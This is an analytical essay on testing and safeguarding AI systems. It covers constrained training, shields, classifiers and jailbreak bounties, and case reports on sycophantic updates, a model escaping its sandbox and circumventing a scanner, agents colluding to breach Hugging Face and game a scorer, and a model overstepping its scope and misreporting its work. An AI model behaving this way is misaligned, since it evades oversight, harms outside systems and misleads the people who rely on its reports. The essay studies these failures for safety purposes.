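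The forecasts also depend on future users making requests similar to those of past users. A single model's rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than rates did between successive models, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers therefore recommend using the most recent conversations. But if the next model can make payments for its users, even those conversations won't include the requests people will make once they know it can.

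## Tests of enforced constraints

A developer who can't predict what users will ask of an agent can still limit what it does. The limit can come from training, from a filter that checks the policy's inputs and outputs while it runs, or from restrictions on the files, networks and accounts the system can reach. To stop the bug-fixing agent from deleting a customer's files, the developer could penalise deletions in training, have a filter check each command before it runs, or withhold permission to delete anything. But a trained constraint may lapse in situations unlike the training tasks, a filter may misjudge a command, and a permission may be broader than the developer thought.

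### Putting a price on broken rules

Constrained training gives each output a cost as well as a reward. In the version that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, the developer looks for the policy that will

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

E[r] and E[c] are the average reward and average cost of the policy's outputs, and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept (not a distance, as in earlier formulas). Training algorithms usually turn this limit into a price, using the Lagrangian

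L = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d)

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm changes the policy to raise L and keeps adjusting the price. It raises λ while the average cost is above d, and lowers it, though never below zero, while the average cost is under d.

Suppose a careful fix earns the agent a reward of 0.6 at a cost of 0, while a shortcut that deletes a file earns 0.9 at a cost of 1. The developer sets d, the limit on average cost, at 0.02. After subtracting the penalty, the shortcut is worth 0.9 − λ, so the best policy always takes it when λ is below 0.3 and never takes it when λ is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3 the two are worth the same, and the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut in 2% of tasks, for an average reward of 0.606. That policy deletes a file in 20,000 of every million tasks but still satisfies the constraint, because the constraint limits only the average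 cost and doesn't rule out any particular action.

The sudden switch at 0.3 also suggests why this kind of training can be unsteady. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reported in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that such methods oscillate and overshoot, so agents break their constraints during training. The usual update bases the penalty for violations on those accumulated so far. They made the penalty also respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing, which damped the oscillations.

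They tested this on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019 to measure whether agents respect constraints while they are still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) describes the benchmark's three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged machine), which reach goals, press buttons and push objects while avoiding hazards and vases. The cost limit here also applies to an average. *ActSafe* (2024) sets it at 25, following the 2019 benchmark, so a robot can break the rules repeatedly and still pass.

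### A learned cost

No program can detect every harmful sentence the way a simulator can detect every collision with a vase, so Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model alongside the reward model. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

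The researchers first required that no answer to any prompt have a cost above zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Because costs can be negative, very harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. In an invented example, 99 answers with a cost of −1 each and one with a cost of +20 have an average cost of −0.79, which would satisfy a limit of −0.5.

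The method still worked well on average. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model became more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for the harm penalty, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight did. But the test prompts came partly from collections designed to provoke harm, so 2.45% is not a failure rate in ordinary use. The study covered only single replies.

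The constraint is also only as good as the cost model, which, like a learned reward, can be accurate on average and still make a serious mistake. In the first round, the cost model correctly labelled 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe. In the two later rounds, after researchers had added prompts from red teaming, its accuracy was about 85%.

Later methods require more than a good average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) requires a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD should help with the offsetting problem. Neither method makes a learned cost model more accurate.

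### When the conditions change

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether constraints that hold in training also hold elsewhere. They used eight constrained training algorithms to produce policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on a single patient. The targets were blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time and a standard risk index below 5.

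Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on their training patients. On new patients, all seven missed both, and time in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth kept even its training patients in the healthy range only 37% of the time.

Training on one patient is a harsh test. The researchers chose it because data on individual patients are scarce, but a developer who trained on a hundred varied patients would probably see a smaller gap. Still, the result held across quite different algorithms, and it shows that meeting a constraint in training is poor evidence that a policy will meet it under new conditions. *SAFTER* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes strong performance from a policy trained together with a safety filter when the geometry of the surroundings changes, in simulation and in the real world, though this is a fairly narrow kind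 of change.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute prohibitions as protection against this problem. A policy that behaves well in simulation may still do something terrible after release, but training it never to perform certain extremely harmful acts may prevent the worst of these mistakes. Unlike a Lagrangian penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, an absolute prohibition applies whatever the reward. Barrington argues that little is lost, because if a system would choose to kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a case where people would want it to.

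A prohibition on killing is difficult to apply to risky actions. Banning any chance of killing would rule out driving to the supermarket, while banning only actions certain to kill would allow reckless gambles. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation, for example to the nearest hundredth of a death. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person then rounds to zero, so the system may take that risk if it has a good enough reason. The same chance of killing a million people amounts to one expected death, which the prohibition rules out. Small risks can still add up, so Barrington suggests finer rounding for a system that has already taken some. A million copies of the system would have to keep a shared count of the risks they take.

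A larger problem is that the system also learns the prohibition in training. Developers might use examples with clearly labelled folders to teach an agent never to delete customer data, and the agent might then work for a customer who labels the folder differently. Barrington accepts that a system will look for loopholes and that developers must specify and train the duties well. A trained prohibition therefore gives some protection against mistakes about what is valuable, but much less against mistakes about what the prohibition covers.

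### Shields

Shielding uses a separate program, called a shield, to check each action the policy proposes and block the unsafe ones. The shield works even if the policy has learned nothing about safety. In traditional shielding, engineers use a known model of the system to prove which actions are safe.

Suppose a robot moves at most one metre per step, and a shield blocks any step towards a staircase from a metre away or less. The robot can't fall down the stairs, because any step towards them that the shield allows starts more than a metre from the edge. This proof holds however the robot chooses its steps, but it assumes the one-metre limit. If the robot slides half a metre further on a polished floor, it could fall even though the shield worked as designed.

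Kwon and colleagues had no exact model of a patient, so their shield used a learned one. It predicts blood glucose over the next two hours for each likely action and intervenes against any predicted to take it below 80. The danger threshold is 70, which leaves a margin of 10 for prediction errors. Glucose can therefore fall below 70 after an allowed action only if the model overestimates it by more than 10. If the probability of such an error is at most α, an allowed action keeps glucose at 70 or above with a probability of at least 1 − α.

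The difficulty is that the developer has to estimate α from data. If the patients in that data differ from those the system is used on, the estimate may be wrong. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes the same point about guarantees for planning systems in general. Even a correct α applies only to a single decision. If α is 1% and errors are independent, the theorem allows up to a 63% chance of at least one dangerous episode in 100 decisions.

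The shield in the experiment was also weaker than the theorem assumes. It made risky actions less likely without ruling them out, and it stopped making predictions while glucose was between 60 and 80, where small errors had led it to overreact. Below 60, it applied a fixed emergency rule that needs no prediction.

The shield still helped. In type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, two of the stronger algorithms gained about 14 percentage points of time in range. Gains in type 1 were smaller. Kwon and colleagues report an average of 6.08 points, but their figures for all eight algorithms average 4.5. The higher number fits only if one excludes the two algorithms that got slightly worse. Some patients without a pump spent more time in range but had less stable glucose. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did more harm than good, because its corrections overshot and triggered opposite corrections,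 so developers need to test the policy and shield together. All of these results come from simulation, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal could invalidate the predictions.

A shield for the bug-fixing agent would have to predict what each command does. A cleanup script that removes only temporary files in most repositories might erase the only copy of a customer's records in another.

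### Proof instead of tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems generally. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

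Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. They also cite distribution shift and evaluation awareness as reasons for doubt. They conclude that developers of dangerous systems should have to give positive, quantitative grounds for safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they note, while modern bridges, designed with a deeper theory, fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade.

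The obvious objection is that nobody can define harm or model the world well enough. A bridge engineer can calculate loads from well-understood physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a hospital's staff will do with a faulty billing report. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using definitions for particular settings or several specifications at once, perhaps learned from data. They also want the world model to cover every relevant future effect and err on the side of caution.

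These answers have drawbacks. A learned specification has to be tested like any other learned model, which brings back the uncertainty that the proof was meant to remove. A cautious world model has to allow for many possible outcomes, and the more it allows for, the fewer useful actions the verifier can prove safe. For example, if the model allows that any change to a billing system might delay someone's treatment, the only option the verifier can prove safe is to leave the system unpatched.

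The objection is much weaker for narrow claims. "The agent never writes outside its working directory" is easy to specify, and the relevant part of the world is an operating system, which engineers built and can inspect. A proof of that claim would cover every command the agent could issue, including ones no tester thought of. It would not establish whether the patches themselves are harmful. A proof also has explicit assumptions that critics can examine one at a time, whereas the assumptions behind a test score often go unstated.

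### Filters on prompts and replies

Most of the evidence on filters for language models concerns jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, while the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

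In the main test, 183 active participants tried to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that drew out all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product.

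A later version was practical. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. However, the best evidence of robustness comes from a different filter, which withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of whom had found a universal jailbreak.

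After the trial, Anthropic could no longer claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company did not change the classifiers during the week. It said that it would use the results in later versions, but did not name particular changes. It found and fixed errors in its automatic grader, which had refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Participants had an easier job than real attackers would, because they could learn from the grader whether an answer was good enough, and because a company would normally investigate users who repeatedly trigger its filters.

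Testing had already exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak against the prototype succeeded because the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier had correctly flagged the reply. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had revealed weaknesses that came from judging prompts and replies separately, so the new classifier judges them together. This took more computation, which the researchers reduced by screening all traffic with a lightweight check and passing only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the lightweight check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity, which needs almost no extra computation. It passed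 on about 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screening, then a stronger classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
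| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that gets usable answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The saving in cost is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Even if the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. False refusals also fell less than the paper's comparison with the earlier 0.38% suggests, because the older design's rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it themselves.

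Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found none in the version with lightweight screening, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Because this kind of programme has already missed a weakness, finding none in the final system is weaker evidence of safety than it would seem from the hours spent, especially since an attacker can reuse and share a single working method.

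### Two layers that each miss 1%

Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The share of harmful requests that get past two filters is the share that the first misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. If each filter misses 1% of harmful requests, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the second filter also misses 1% of the requests that the first missed.

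| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Harmful requests that get past both |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Only the top row describes independent failures. Dalrymple and colleagues make independence a condition when they recommend combining redundant components, but failures can easily be correlated without any obvious shared fault. Suppose 2% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and each of two filters catches all the easy ones but misses half of the hard ones, independently of the other filter. Each filter then misses 1% of harmful requests overall, but a quarter of the hard requests get past both, which is 1 in 200 of all harmful requests. An attacker who learns to send only hard requests will get past both filters one time in four.

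Sharma and colleagues tested layered defences on a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The reply classifier let through a quarter of the attacks that the prompt classifier had missed. If it would also let through a quarter of all attacks on its own, the two classifiers fail independently, but if it would normally let through only one in twenty, they tend to miss the same attacks.

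Building the layers differently seems to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they compared the pairs, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

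A developer can check independence directly by sending every test attack to each layer separately and counting how many get past both. This takes far more testing than measuring each layer's miss rate alone. By the rule of three, about 300 attacks without a miss support the claim that one layer misses at most 1% of attacks. Supporting the claim that at most 1 in 10,000 attacks get past both layers takes about 30,000 attacks, with none getting past both.

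Limits on access are a useful additional layer because they don't depend on recognising harm. An agent without a password for the customer's database can't erase it, even if two filters misclassify its command. These limits can also fail, as the containment failures of 2026 showed, but a misconfigured network and a misclassified command usually have different causes. However, access limits can't protect data that the agent must be able to change to do its job. If fixing a bug requires changing records in the live database, the developer has to grant that access, and safety again depends on whether the filters can distinguish repairs from destructive commands.

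## Case reports: what testing missed and what it caught

Experiments can measure how well a test or safeguard works on its own. In a company, somebody also has to notice the result, believe it and act on it, often while colleagues are waiting to release the model. OpenAI has described four cases in enough detail to trace these steps.

### GPT-4o: the flattering update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's tests.

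Training combined several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each change moves a tenth of the total weight from the main signal to the ratings.

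| Version | Weight on the main signal | Reward for the honest reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Either change alone | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A developer who tests either change alone will find that training still favours honesty. With both changes, training favours flattery.

OpenAI also tested the combined model. It did well on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of real users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

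The only warning came from expert testers who had talked with the updated model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the positive results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. A policy trained to please users will tend to please trial users too.

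By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault could reach many people over one weekend.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. This seems sensible, but hindsight makes the testers' warning look stronger than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones, their unease only doubles the odds that an update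 is bad.

### The long-horizon model: tests that were too short

The GPT-4o tests left out a kind of behaviour, and OpenAI later found that its tests also left out very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI let staff use it on a limited scale, with monitoring, and saw behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

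Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and published its work.

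OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but it shows that shutting off an agent doesn't always undo what it has done.

Persistence makes short tests misleading. If each attempt to escape a sandbox has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, an agent that gives up after three attempts will escape 0.3% of the time. An equally skilled agent that makes 1,000 attempts in the same sandbox will escape 63% of the time.

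A second incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's controls, which mostly judged one action at a time. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it worked around the scanner. It wrote openly about what it was doing, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

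OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. This action seems to have been low-severity mostly by luck, because the command timed out.

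The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and it selected the tasks because the model had already failed on them, so the replay can't show how the safeguards handle new kinds of misbehaviour. The model also may not try the same thing twice, so a run without incident might just mean that it didn't try. More encouragingly, OpenAI found that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring limited access, though it gives no figures for this either.

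The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but argued that the repair left the main problem in place. The monitor catches attempts to get around restrictions but doesn't remove whatever leads the model to make them. thezvi doubts that forgotten instructions were the cause. OpenAI's account can't settle this, because OpenAI reported what the safeguards caught but not how often the repaired model still tried to get around restrictions.

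thezvi also points out that models have mostly escaped in order to report that they had finished a task, which is how developers found out. Escapes for other reasons might go unnoticed.

### Hugging Face: when the test does the damage

OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators found evidence that agents in one of its safety evaluations had broken into Hugging Face.

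The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests before release to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the model could do.

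Safety during the test therefore depended heavily on containment. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network. The design was also supposed to isolate the agents from one another.

Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the package store, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

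OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It had completed a cycle of testing and repair, but on 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages and reached the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

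OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

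Testing a single agent in a sealed sandbox could not have revealed how the agents behaved as a group. Together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

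Reading a few transcripts might not have revealed it either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them were on the message board. If the share was 3%, someone who read 20 random transcripts would have had a 54% chance of seeing none from those agents.

Together, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI began to suspect its agents only after 19 July, when their activity inside its systems set off another alert.

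The two investigations disagree about the motive. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the agents had discovered a general way to produce the flags within four hours but held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check.

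This disagreement affects which fix would work. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were looking for answers, but it would help much less if they were trying to work out how the scorer worked.

According to both accounts, impossible tasks played a large part. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

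Training had contributed too. OpenAI later found in a review that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs for the main model involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and earned a reward.

OpenAI shut down that model and the evaluation, then tightened the isolation of its research systems. It extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, previously concentrated on internal coding work, to more of its training runs and evaluations. It claims that the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but people had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the evaluations had continued or soon resumed. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish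 within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the monitor.

An early test of these changes came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than in July, though still slower than the rule seems to intend. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models while it added safeguards.

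OpenAI also says that its production software and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If that preliminary result holds up, the risk from a released product is much lower than the incident suggests. But the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety review before release would have come too late or not at all. Iterative testing assumes that a failure during testing does little harm, so when a model can break into other companies' systems, the developer needs evidence of safety before testing starts.

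More incidents came to light in September. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins at a German coding forum and a community service that distributes Ruby software, and attempts against the websites of two US government bodies. It also reports more than 50 cases in which agents posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites. OpenAI agents accessed Australian government systems without authorisation in June, affecting four public bodies, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI apologised for not telling the authorities sooner.

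Anthropic's Mythos also escaped a sandbox, as thezvi notes, though testers had told it to try. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that testing stopped

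OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because of what its internal tests found. Most of the public information comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether it followed instructions and pursued the intended goals. It sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable when describing what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

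Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, alongside these faults, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

If a test fails because a package is missing, the bug-fixing agent should find the package, but if it fails because the agent lacks permission to open a customer's database, the agent should stop and ask. Rewarding finished tasks encourages the agent to push on in both cases, and penalizing overreach may teach it to give up in both. The developer has to train and test the agent on both kinds of obstacle, and the agent has to tell them apart.

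The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also depends on how well that model behaved. OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol. In the UK institute's simulations, however, Astra was more likely than Sol to go outside its scope. The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both results could be right.

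OpenAI also had a test that closely resembled the Hugging Face incident. It used some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a second flag placed in the software surrounding the task as bait for a model willing to cheat. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, questions this evidence on the grounds of evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises the bait could leave it alone and still cheat elsewhere. The post leaves open the possibility that GPT-6 Astra is faking good behaviour, but doesn't show that it is.

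After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it would look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out in November, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

Their system card suggests that the repair only partly worked. Both models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but according to the highlights that thezvi quotes, they were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. So OpenAI seems to have reversed much of the general decline, but the models it released still had one form of the reporting problem. The highlights compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much the repair achieved.

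OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. thezvi calls this only a partial fix.

The omissions matter more for GPT-6.2 Astra than for a weaker model because it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI itself. The system card warns that a model could corrupt later safety research by giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. A researcher who trusts an account that leaves out an obstacle could draw the wrong conclusion, even if the agent wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

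GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest success for pre-deployment testing among the four cases, but also the hardest to assess. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how often the model overstepped its limits or how large a decline the company would have accepted. The model never reached the public, so nobody can compare its test results with its behavior in public use.

### Which cases become public

Companies have little reason to announce the routine faults their tests find, and no one can report faults that remain undiscovered. The public record therefore consists mainly of failures that came to light and test findings dramatic enough to make the news.

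This makes it impossible to estimate a detection rate from the public record. Suppose two developers each build 20 models with a serious fault. The first developer catches 18 of the faults in testing but announces only two of those catches, and both of the faults it missed become public. The second developer catches only two and announces both, and two of the 18 it missed become public. Each developer's public record shows two catches and two misses, but the first caught 90% of its faults and the second caught 10%.

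A rise in reported catches would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that tests are getting better, models are getting worse, or companies are disclosing more. To help readers tell these explanations apart, developers would have to publish how many models they tested and held back, how many alerts they dismissed, and how many faults they found only after release.

Developers also control much of what outsiders can learn about a single case. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts, far too many for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about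 $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Their investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's repairs would reliably remove the cause. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI took about that long between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing its successor.

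## Whether evidence from today's models carries over to stronger ones

Finding the root cause of a fault in one model helps with the next model only if the next one fails in similar ways. That is usually a fair assumption for successive versions of the same product. Some researchers argue that the assumption will fail when it matters most, once an AI system can overpower the people who run it.

### Why the first attempt might have to succeed

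The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Some future AI system will be able to overpower its makers or stop them from correcting it.
2. If that system has harmful aims, nobody will get a second chance.
3. Developers therefore have to do all their testing on systems that lack this ability.
4. Gaining the ability changes how a system behaves, in ways that tests of weaker systems can't reliably reveal.

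If all four are true, a developer could test and repair weaker systems for decades and still have no direct evidence about the system that matters most. Trust in that system would depend on a theory of how it differs from its predecessors, and the theory would have to be right the first time.

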